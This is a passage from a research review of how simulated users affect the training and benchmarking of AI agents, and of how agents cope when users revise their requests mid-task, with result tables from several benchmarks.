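Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues find that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. Both studies found that simulated users raised the average success rate, by about 5 points in one and by up to 14 in the other. The studies disagree only about the hardest tasks, partly because of how Seshadri and colleagues selected those tasks.

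The simulated user's mistakes may account for more. Different people make different mistakes, but a single model simulating the user may misread a task in every run, which would produce a success rate of 0%. Zhou and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by averaging over many simulators, so one model's mistakes would matter less.

The studies also treated careless participants differently. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If GPT-5 also removed people who were confused rather than careless, the human success rate of 63.6% is too high, and simulated users make tasks even easier than the study suggests.

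Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated users would rank two agents in the same order as people would. For a developer choosing between agents, that ranking matters more than the exact success rate.

### Changing only the simulator during training

Suh and colleagues tested simulated users for training, with human judges. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in conversations of up to five exchanges. They kept the reward, the judges and the starting model the same and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to play a user. Another was the same model trained on WildChat, a collection of messages that real users had written to ChatGPT models.

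For the final test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. They worked for at least five turns, and at each turn they saw both replies side by side and continued from the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with learned simulator vs untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
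| Learned vs role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, although it raised the assistant's reward. Training with the learned simulator led to a moderate improvement. Participants often described the resulting assistant as more natural and more attentive to context, but it tended to lose when they wanted a short reply or a strict format. This is a concern because "make it shorter" is an obvious revision to ask for in a draft.

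Suh and colleagues also tried more elaborate simulators and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three other language models check each reply against a list of criteria. All the simulators in the table are versions of Qwen.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against untrained assistant (%) | Criteria met (%) |
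|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1 |
| Role-playing, 14B | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-playing after a real first message, 14B | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Role-playing with personas, 14B | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Role-playing with personas, newer 14B | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Role-playing with personas, newer 32B | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| Learned, 7B | 67.9 | 60.7 |
| Learned, 14B | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| Learned, 32B | 75.0 | 64.8 |

Giving simulated users personas, such as an impatient user, helped, but using a larger or newer model to play them made no significant difference. Size did help simulators trained to imitate real messages, mostly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is probably because a larger model learns to imitate those messages more closely, whereas a larger role-playing model only writes more fluently.

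These gains are larger than those in the human study. WildBench may make the learned simulator look better than it is because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, although the researchers kept the two sets separate.

The advantage also depended on the kind of task. Compared with the basic role-playing simulator, the learned one raised the share of criteria met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in maths, coding or how well the assistant kept to a required length or format. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem-solving than on dealing with the user. Most experiments on revised requests use maths, code or formatting rules, where the case for realistic simulators is weakest. The human study covered only writing, where realism seems to help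 most.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

An assistant may score well because it has learned the habits of one simulated user. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-playing simulator | Trained with learned simulator |
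|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Learned from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-playing simulator, but almost ten points separate them with either learned simulator. A researcher who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the difference that people later noticed. The last row matters most because neither assistant had trained with that simulator, which learned from chats with different AI models in a different period.

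The gap can also grow as the conversation continues. An assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind at later turns when tested with the learned simulator, probably because its training had never included such awkward follow-up messages.

UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. A type of simulator that improves training for open-ended chat can therefore be a poor substitute for real customers in a benchmark. The setting may explain the difference, because playing a customer with order numbers and conditions is unlike most of the chats UserLM-8B was trained on.

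### How often real users revise

None of these experiments varied how often users revised their requests. The best evidence on real revisions comes from records of people working with coding agents, which involve no simulated users or training. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own agent, Claude Code, and includes a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In the table, "vibe coding" means that the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept.

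| What the source counts | Source | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that users interrupt | Baumann and colleagues | 4.5 |
| Turns that new users interrupt | Anthropic | 5 |
| Turns that experienced users interrupt | Anthropic | about 9 |
| Interruptions meant to change the requirements | Anthropic | 5 |
| Turns in which users push back | Baumann and colleagues | 45.7 |
| Vibe-coding sessions led by a "mind changer" | Baumann and colleagues | 4.6 |
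| Other sessions led by a "mind changer" | Baumann and colleagues | 8.0 |
| Multi-turn sessions with an explicit error signal | *PersonaForge* | 38.7 |

Most of the time, users interrupt an agent for reasons other than revising their request. In one case from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much.

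If new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%, and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, then new users interrupt to revise a request in about one turn in 400, and experienced users in about one in 220. The true rate of revision must be higher, because people can also wait for the agent to finish before changing the request.

The pushback figure, by contrast, is too high because it includes complaints about errors, and even its "corrections" category mixes reminders such as "I said X not Y" with real changes such as "actually, let's do X instead". The language model that labeled the messages agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Real users therefore revise somewhere between a fraction of 1% and 46% of the time, a range too wide to judge whether the 2% in Zhao and colleagues' training run was realistic.

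The figures for mind changers are more relevant. These users change the overall goal partway through, for example by asking the agent to hide a command and later to remove it. Combining the two rates gives about one session in fifteen. But the label describes a session's main pattern, so a user who revises once but otherwise makes detailed corrections may count as an "expert nitpicker", the most common type. The labelling model matched human annotators in only 69% of sessions.

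*PersonaForge* uses a keyword search to count error signals, not revisions. It also takes a quarter of its sessions from SWE-chat, so the two datasets don't independently confirm each other.

### When people revise and how much they say

Developers often step in just before the agent starts changing things. In 14.7% of the interruptions Baumann and colleagues studied, the last tool the agent had used was the one that marks the end of planning, although that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. At that point a user can still change direction without undoing any work.

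Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often. Their revisions are therefore more likely to come after the agent has edited files or run commands. In the *PersonaForge* data, 36.0% of corrections follow tool use.

Many later corrections start with a vague request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 cases in which developers visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 26.95% of them, the agent had misread the developer's intent, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the developer had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for "pagination" and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. The transcript can't show whether the correction that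 follows discloses what the developer originally wanted or revises it. About a quarter of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so this evidence overlaps with the other two collections.

These records come from programmers, many of them early adopters, so the rates may not hold for people booking hotels. But the customers in Zhou and colleagues' study could be just as brief. When the agent had the wrong booking, one participant twice wrote only "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead with another part of the request.

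### Do simulated revisions resemble real ones?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a count of words that suggest a change of plan, which Zhou and colleagues call "pivots". The counts don't consistently suggest that simulated users change their minds too readily. GPT-4o used pivots in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, but in the smaller test of prompts, GPT-5-mini used them less often than people did (8% against 12%).

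The count is also a poor measure of revision, because it relies on a search for words such as "instead" and "on second thought". One simulated customer wrote "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead", which changes how the agent should look up the account but not what the customer wants. The search would also match a participant's opening request for the same luggage set "just in red instead".

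Other evidence suggests that simulated users differ from real ones in three ways. Their scripted revisions are easier to recognise. These revisions also come at fixed times, whereas developers often revise their requests in response to a plan or a result. And some benchmarks put several changes into every conversation, although most real sessions probably contain few. Frequent revisions are reasonable in training because a model needs practice with rare events, but a model trained on revisions in every conversation might over-update by treating every question as a revision.

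None of the three studies with human participants tested revisions specifically. Suh and colleagues' participants could change their minds about a draft, but the results show which reply they preferred, not whether the assistant followed a change. The other two studies gave people a fixed task. Some of these tasks include a fallback, as do four of the six examples that Seshadri and colleagues print. In one, the customer wants a one-litre water bottle and will accept a different material if that bottle is out of stock. A participant who asks for the original bottle and then accepts another acts out a conditional replacement, but neither study reports results for these tasks separately.

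## How do agents cope when the request changes while they are working?

When a user tells a browsing agent to "make it Porto" halfway through a task, the agent may already have typed Lisbon into a search form, filtered the results or paid for a room. Undoing this work takes further actions, and the agent can't recover a non-refundable payment. If the message arrives before the first search, the agent has nothing to undo. In either case, it should keep the parts of its plan that still apply, such as comparing prices and checking for breakfast.

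*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using an online map to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the old starting point stays in the map's "From" field and the agent reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent edits the field, recalculates the route and answers. The failure is stale anchoring with an extra cause. The old starting point is still on the page, where it can make the answer wrong even if the model has registered the new one.

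All the results below come from tests of agents, and none involves reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

### Comparing runs with and without the update

InterruptBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, uses 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message that together mean the same as the original. The later message adds a missing detail, corrects a wrong one or removes an unnecessary one. The additions are close to disclosures, because they reveal part of the original task that the opening request left out.

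The researchers also ran each agent on the opening request without sending the message, then graded the result against the final request. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, calculated from their counts of paired outcomes.

| Later message | Six models, message never sent | Six models, message sent | Claude Opus 4.5, never sent | Claude Opus 4.5, sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 10.6 | 36.0 | 13.3 | 55.2 |
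| Corrects a detail | 2.7 | 33.6 | 2.4 | 53.9 |
| Withdraws a detail | 20.5 | 34.2 | 30.3 | 51.5 |

The kind of change made little difference to agents' success when they received the message, but a large difference when they didn't. Almost no agent could solve a task while working from a wrong detail, but Opus solved 50 of the 165 withdrawal tasks without learning of the withdrawal. Zou and colleagues had required every message to change the correct answer, so either some of the withdrawn conditions didn't affect the answer despite this requirement, or Opus ignored them. Success on a withdrawal task is therefore weak evidence that the agent dropped the condition because the user withdrew it.

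The runs without the message show how well an agent can do by luck or by ignoring part of the request, but not how well it would do with the whole request from the start. Opus's 54% after a correction might be close to its best on these tasks or far below it, so InterruptBench can't measure how much the interruption itself lowers performance.

Results from a version with up to three messages suggest that agents cope less well with several changes than with one. Each opening request mixes missing, wrong and surplus details, and the agent needs all three messages to recover the original task. Success rises with each message, from 5.5% with none to 41.8% with three for Opus, as expected when the agent is receiving more of the request. The single-message tests end in the same 165 tasks, and success averaged 34.6% across them, compared with 30.0% with three messages. Four of the six models did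 clearly worse with three, and Opus lost about 12 points. The opening requests also differed, so the number of changes may not be the only cause.

### What an interruption costs

Agents that received an extra detail took about as many actions as agents that didn't, but wrote more text. Depending on the model, they took between one action fewer and 0.8 more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 44% more output tokens for almost the same number of actions. When Opus succeeded both with and without the extra detail, it took 1.9 fewer actions when it received the detail, which suggests that it built on its earlier work instead of starting again.

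Opus took fewer actions when it received a correction or withdrawal than when it didn't, averaging 12.0 against 16.3 for corrections and 12.1 against 20.2 for withdrawals. This is probably because an agent that never gets the message keeps pursuing a request that is wrong or too narrow, and may search for something that doesn't exist. The difference doesn't show that agents adapt with little effort.

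Most agents that recovered did so quickly. When the user added a detail, Opus had solved about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. However, in the four cases where an added detail turned a success by Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a failure, the agent took almost 22 more actions on average.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures wasted work more directly. Its simulated customers move through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, then checking transactions, then disputing one, so most of the changes are task switches. On new retail tasks, 89.1% of GPT-4o's tool calls counted as redundant, often because the agent repeated a lookup it had just made. That figure is probably too high, because the measure also penalises more than two calls to the same function, even when they may concern different orders. The rate was only 13.5% on new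 airline tasks, so it depends heavily on the kind of work.

### Suitable responses in unsuccessful tasks

*DynaRev*, the web benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 76 tasks with additions, 62 with replacements and 43 with conditional replacements. Tasks have an average of about seven conditions, and the agent can take at most 100 actions. A judge model looks at up to three actions after each revision and decides whether they fit the new request. At the end, the judge checks every condition against the agent's answer and the pages the agent visited.

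| Model | Suitable immediate responses (%) | Conditions met at the end (%) | Tasks fully solved (%) | Tasks with under a tenth of conditions met (%) | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.8 | 69.8 | 43.1 | 18.2 | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 60.4 | 39.2 | 30.9 | 50.9 |
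| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8 | 59.8 | 28.2 | 13.3 | 24.9 |

All five models responded suitably to about two thirds of revisions, but fully solved only 28.2% to 43.1% of tasks. Much of this gap arises because a suitable response requires a few sensible actions, such as opening a price filter, while full success requires every condition to hold at the end, including those from the opening request. If an agent met each of seven conditions independently with a 70% chance, it would meet all seven only 8% of the time. The models did much better than that because their failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen met almost none of the conditions in 31% of tasks and all of them in 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol met a similar share of conditions overall but more often completed only part of a task.

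If an agent never reaches the point where a revision is due, the final score counts that revision's conditions as failures, but the response rate leaves the revision out.

An agent's first few actions after a revision are a poor guide to the result. Depending on the model, agents eventually met 59% to 72% of the revision's conditions when they first responded suitably and 47% to 70% when they did not. The difference was 12 points for GPT-6.1 Sol but at most 5 for the others. Agents could therefore recover from a poor start or lose a condition after a good one. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose a more expensive one.

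AgentChangeBench shows the same gap between acknowledging a change and carrying it out. An agent counts as having recovered from a goal change if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer to a human, whether or not it then achieves the goal. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes, but its overall score for completing those tasks was 59.5%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest rate of full success in *DynaRev*, but it also helped to build the tasks, determined when revisions arrived and graded the results. This is one reason for caution about the ranking, because the grading may favour the model's own way of working.

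### Is the revision to blame?

Agents in *DynaRev* met only 62% to 74% of the conditions in the opening request and 58% to 76% of those in the first revision, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in the web tasks themselves. Scores fell to between 29% and 69% from the fourth revision onwards, but only the longer tasks have that many revisions, and agents reach those revisions with fewer actions left.

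A proper control would give the same agent the final request at the start. Zhang and colleagues ran this control for 30 tasks with additions. Averaged over the five models, agents met 69.5% of conditions with the whole request upfront and 70.6% when it arrived in stages. Individual models differed, however:

| Model | Simpler web tasks: all at once → in stages | Research tasks: all at once → in stages |
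|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.1 → 87.0 | 30.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 82.2 → 98.3 | 33.7 → 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 → 82.0 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.9 → 88.4 | 61.6 → 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.9 → 83.2 | 73.8 → 57.0 |

Receiving the request in stages can help an agent by dividing a long task into manageable parts, or hurt it by making it redo work. It usually required more actions. Each cell covers only 15 tasks, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

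No such control exists for the 105 tasks with replacements or conditional replacements, the ones that require an agent to abandon an instruction, so the low success rates in *DynaRev* can't be attributed to revisions. Its replacements are also fairly mild, because they change preferences such as colour or price range but never the core of the task, such as a destination.

The IntentFlux benchmark includes the missing control. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tool-use tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel. The agent received either the final request directly or a conversation with additions, replacements and withdrawals. In some conversations, the user restated the final request at the end.

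| How the agent received the request | Partial credit (%) | Tasks fully solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final request given directly | 69.7 | 19 |
| Changes, no restatement | 59.4 | 19 |
| Changes, then a full restatement | 72.0 | 19 |

The changes lowered partial credit by about ten points (uncertainty range roughly 3 to 18) but didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent solved completely. The tasks may have been so hard that the agent could solve only the easiest 19%, with or without the changes. Restating the request at the end removed the loss, so a simulated user who sums up at the end can hide the problem that a benchmark is meant to measure.

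The losses were much larger when models answered at the end of a conversation instead of acting throughout. Across eight models and tasks such as code, maths and database queries, the rate of full success fell from 58–64% when the final request was given directly to 18–26% after the heaviest series of changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop, since an equally long conversation without changes lowered Qwen's average score only from 77.8% to 73.4%. Some errors in tool calls came from putting a new value in the wrong place, much as an agent might enter Porto as the departure city. In such cases the agent noticed the revision but got a detail wrong that should have stayed the same.

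### When the message arrives

InterruptBench and *DynaRev* time their revisions differently. Zou and colleagues first record the agent's run on the opening request, then replay it and insert the revision 60% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues insert it after the agent reaches a milestone that any successful run should reach, such as seeing the results of the first flight search.

If the user's revision always arrives after a fixed percentage of an agent's actions, it can reach two agents at different stages of the task. Suppose two agents each take 20 actions to book a hotel in Lisbon, and the user says "make it Porto" 60% of the way through, after the twelfth action. The first agent saw its search results after four actions and is now filling in the booking form, which it has to abandon. The second has only just received a list of hotels. A difference in their scores could come from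 how far each had got or from how well each handles revisions.

*DynaRev* includes a measurement of how far the two methods diverge. For the first revision in each task, the relative position is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{t}{L},\ 1\right)$$

where $t$ is the step at which the milestone triggers the revision and $L$ is the number of steps the same agent takes to complete the opening request alone. The average was 56.8%, close to the 60% used in InterruptBench, but with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. On the same task, the earliest and latest agents typically differed by 36 points.

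Milestones fix the stage of the task at which the revision arrives, but not how many actions the agent has left. An agent that reaches the search results at step 20 has 80 actions left for the revision, while one that gets there at step 70 has 30. If an agent declares the task finished before reaching the milestone, it gets the revision then, as a follow-up instead of an interruption. The method also relies on a model to recognise the milestone. When two people checked 30 cases, one judged the timing right in 90% and the other in 77%.

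Interrupting at milestones is better for comparing agents, since it makes the work to be revised more alike. It could also mimic developers who interrupt a coding agent just as it finishes planning. Interrupting at a fixed percentage of the way through is more useful for testing how the same agent copes with earlier and later messages. Zou and colleagues used fixed percentages and concluded that large models do better with late interruptions and smaller ones with early ones. Opus fits this pattern, as its score rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came at four fifths, but Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. The published results for the smaller models are also unreliable, because the figures for Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four positions.

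In other benchmarks, the agent's behavior affects when the request changes. Rana and colleagues' simulated customers may move to their next goal after the agent takes a helpful step or asks whether they need anything else. In Drift-Bench++, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, the request may change sooner if the agent asks many questions.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes 152 interactive tasks with desktop software such as image and video editors. The user writes after a set number of steps, when the agent asks a question, or when the agent reports that it has finished. GPT-5.4 solved 27.6% of these tasks and Kimi K2.6 solved 25.7%. Both did better when the user corrected an existing or attempted result than when the user interrupted the work, which fits the idea that a half-finished plan is harder to repair than a specific mistake. However, there were only 17 correction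 tasks and 21 interruption tasks, and the two groups involved different work. Both agents did worst on tasks where they needed to ask for missing information, because they usually guessed instead.

### Keeping the work and restating the request

An agent that receives a revision can carry on from where it is or start again. In *DynaRev*, Zhang and colleagues compared six ways of handling revisions, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the tasks. "Rewriting" combines all the instructions so far into one current request. "Clearing" deletes the record of the agent's past actions and observations, while "resetting" also returns the browser to its starting state.

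| What happens at each revision | Conditions met (%) | Actions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 64.7 | 50.3 | 807 |
| Rewrite the request | 71.8 | 44.9 | 659 |
| Clear the history | 64.8 | 53.6 | 667 |
| Clear and rewrite | 66.3 | 52.8 | 673 |
| Reset the browser | 58.6 | 59.7 | 692 |
| Reset and rewrite | 52.5 | 61.5 | 844 |

Rewriting the request while keeping everything else gave the best score and took the fewest actions. Resetting the browser hurt performance because the pages the agent has found and the filters it has set often remain useful after a revision. In the hotel example, the agent can change the city in the search form and keep the price limit and the breakfast filter.

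The 100-action limit makes resetting look worse than it might in practice. An agent that starts again has to repeat its work with the actions it has left, and some runs ended because the agent ran out. Rewriting also helped less after a reset cleared the history, and the score was then lower with rewriting than without it. The results come from one model and have no uncertainty range, so the finding that agents should keep their progress is more convincing than the exact benefit of rewriting.

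The IntentFlux results also suggest that stating the current request works better than shortening the history. Two systems that summarise or compress a long conversation scored 35.4% and 39.2%, about the same as an agent without them (36.7%). A summary can keep both Lisbon and Porto, leaving the model to choose between them, and can keep conclusions that depended on Lisbon, such as a decision to stay near a particular station. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' own system, StateForge, updates a list of current requirements after each message and removes conclusions that no longer follow. It raised the score to 46.7%. In a separate comparison, however, an ordinary recap of the conversation did about as well with the same amount of computation, so the list may not be necessary.

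Restating the request or resetting the browser cannot undo a payment or unsend an email. This problem doesn't arise in InterruptBench, because its messages never invalidate an agent's progress. *DynaRev* does not report separate results for revisions that arrive after an irreversible action, so its advice to continue from the current state applies to searches and forms, where an agent can still change what it has entered.

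## Does responsiveness learned from simulated users transfer to agentic tasks?

Agents trained with simulated users often improve on tasks outside their training, but the users in most of these experiments keep the same request throughout. Suppose an assistant has learned to book hotels for a simulated guest who sometimes writes "make it Porto". What it learned could carry over in four ways:

- **New tasks.** The assistant also copes when a user redirects a parcel, with tools it has never used.
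- **New kinds of interaction.** It copes when the message arrives while it is working, or when the user can act in the software too.
- **Other simulated users.** It copes when a different language model plays the guest.
- **People.** It copes with real guests.

An assistant that succeeds at one kind of transfer may still fail at others. For example, if it had only learned how one simulator words its changes, it might handle parcel tasks well with that simulator but fail with a different one.

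### New tasks

FACA, which uses each user reaction as credit for the preceding turn, provides the largest gains on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran its reinforcement learning only on airline and retail customer service, then tested the agents on telecom support and banking. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last two columns are averages over three training runs.

| Model and task set | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the outcome only | FACA |
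|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, τ² telecom | 2.6 | 30.7 | 41.2 |
| 8B, τ³ telecom | 28.9 | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| 8B, τ³ banking | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 14B, τ² telecom | 1.8 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| 14B, τ³ telecom | 16.7 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| 14B, τ³ banking | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

On τ² telecom, the 14B model solved between 92 and 98 of the 114 tasks in each run with FACA, and between 28 and 32 with outcome-only training.

But much of this gap seems to come from knowing who can use which tool. In telecom support, only the customer can change settings on the phone. In one pair of 14B runs, FACA solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only agent failed, and in 68 of these the outcome-only agent had reached the test's error limit. In one such conversation, it tried five times to operate the customer's phone itself. The FACA agent made the same mistake twice, then asked the customer to do it. Knowing when to ask is useful in working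 with users, but the customer wanted the same thing throughout. The training hardly helped on banking tasks, which require the agent to find the right rule in a collection of policy documents.

*MUA-RL* used the same two kinds of customer service for its reinforcement learning, after a stage in which the model imitated about 2,000 example conversations. Zhao and colleagues also tested each stage alone. These are the 32B model's scores (%):

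| Task set | Original model | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ² retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| τ² airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| τ² telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| BFCL-V3 (multi-turn tool calls) | 19.6 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench (agent tasks) | 72.5 | 76.6 | – | 82.5 |

Scores rose 17 to 22 points on retail and airline tasks but only 3.5 on telecom, where reinforcement learning mostly recovered performance lost in the imitation stage. On BFCL-V3, reinforcement learning alone made no difference, so most of the transfer came from the imitation stage, whose examples covered nine scenarios.

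The held-out results in *UserRL* are also modest. Training in five environments raised a 4B model's score from 0.14 to 0.51 in one of them, travel planning. In three environments kept out of training, the model went from 20 to 25 correct out of 41 in a game of guessing what the user has in mind, from 107 to 108 out of 125 on search questions, and from 1.74 to 1.81 on a score for working out what a user wants.

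In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on one part of software repair transfers to the whole repair. They trained a 36B model to find the functions responsible for a fault, with a simulated user who began with a vague description and could answer questions. The reward combined task success, a penalty for questions that were hard to answer, and a bonus for respecting the user's preferences about the conversation. On complete repairs with vague descriptions, success rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8. With precise descriptions, success fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. The agent had learned to ask for missing details, which helps when the user has more information to disclose, but when a request is clear at first and changes later, there are no missing details to ask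 about at the start.

### New kinds of interaction

The FACA agents also faced two tests with different rules for who acts when. In Pare-Bench, the agent watches events on a simulated phone, works out what the user might need done and offers to do it. In Co-Gym, the agent and the user work on shared documents and can act at any moment instead of taking turns.

| Test | 8B: outcome only → FACA | 14B: outcome only → FACA |
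|---|---|---|
| Pare-Bench, tasks solved (%) | 6.3 → 10.5 | 10.5 → 13.3 |
| Co-Gym, tasks with a finished result (%) | 75.3 → 80.8 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| Co-Gym, overall score | 37.6 → 40.9 | 36.9 → 40.6 |

These gains are smaller than those in telecom. On Pare-Bench, they are six more tasks out of 143 for the 8B model and four for the 14B model. Each model was evaluated only once, so chance could explain these gains. In Co-Gym's travel-planning tasks, both FACA models finished slightly fewer plans than the outcome-only models. The tests compare two ways of assigning credit and don't include an untrained model, so they can't show how much training with simulated users helped.

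Co-Gym comes closest to having a user interrupt, because the user can write while the agent is working. But neither benchmark is built around revised requests, and Zhao and colleagues' simulated user rarely changed its mind during training. The FACA results therefore support the claim that user-facing tool use transfers, as measured with simulated users, but provide little evidence about responsiveness to revisions.

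### Other simulated users

Changing the language model that plays the user seems to matter less than changing the task. *UserRL* trained its agents with Qwen3-32B as the user, and they still did well when GPT-4o played the user in tests. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5-Nano as the user and tested it with four other models. Its score for finding the right functions was between 54.7 and 58.1 with those models, compared with 56.3 with GPT-5-Nano.

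Other measures varied more. The share of conversations without a tiresome question or an unprompted wrong answer ranged from 75% to 89%, and the share that followed the user's preferences ranged from 83% to 96%. The simulator also grades these qualities, except for a few preferences that fixed rules can check, so some of the variation may come from differences in how strictly it grades.

An agent's advantage with the simulator it trained with can also disappear during training. In an exploratory comparison, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller simulated user and another with a larger one from the same family. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. The result of a single test of transfer between simulators may therefore depend on when training stopped.

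Sun and colleagues also varied users' preferences for the conversation, such as limits on when the agent may ask questions. Training on 12 preferences improved adherence to eight others held out of training. When they removed the reward for following preferences, adherence rose at first and then declined after about 100 steps. In one case, compliance with a preference for the JSON data format fell from about 100% to 30%. Rewarding only task success can therefore teach a model to neglect a standing instruction it used to follow. This could also happen when a user revises a request but leaves the instruction in force.

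### People

Two of these projects tested their agents with people. In *UserRL*, human players replaced GPT-4o in two guessing games. In one of them, the trained 8B model got 32 out of 41 correct with people, up from 23 with GPT-4o. People gave fuller hints than GPT-4o, which mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". This shows that the trained models could use human help, but not that training made them better at it, because no untrained model played with people.

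Sun and colleagues compared the trained agent with the untrained model and GPT-5. They recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software faults with one of the three agents, which were anonymous. The trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of problems, against 70% for the untrained agent and 85% for GPT-5, so participants probably preferred it to the untrained agent because of how it communicated. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%, though some complained that the questions were generic or that the agent kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

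The coding study and the writing study by Suh and colleagues, in which people preferred an assistant trained with a learned simulator, are reasonable evidence that some benefits of training with simulated users carry over to real users. But participants in the coding study had a full description of the fault, and the results don't separate out sessions in which someone changed a request.

### Training on revised tool requests

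No published experiment appears to train one agent with users who revise their requests and a matched agent with users who don't, then interrupt both mid-task. The closest is *IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8B model on tool-use dialogues in which users modify a request, interrupt it with an unrelated one, leave out details or add tasks. In one dialogue, a user asks for a 7:00 alarm and Bluetooth, then changes the alarm to 6:30.

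A language model wrote the users' messages in advance. Training uses PPO, with a reward that deducts 0.5 each time the agent returns to a value the user has replaced. The *StateWise* results suggest using a separate penalty like this. Before each action, the agent also writes a short summary of the current request that keeps replaced values but marks them as stale. Two other training objectives reward good summaries and teach the model to act without a summary as it would with one.

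The table shows some of the results. "Correct values" combines the accuracy of tool calls with the rate of stale values, and a perfect score is 50. "Switches and chains" measures, out of 100, how well the agent moves to a new task and completes linked tool calls. Both scores come from tests with 244 tools that never appeared in training.

| Training | Correct values | Switches and chains | τ² airline (%) | τ² retail (%) | Average of nine measures |
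|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 33.0 | 77.7 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 32.4 | 81.0 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 61.5 |
| PPO with RLSTA's anchors | 33.8 | 83.0 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 62.0 |
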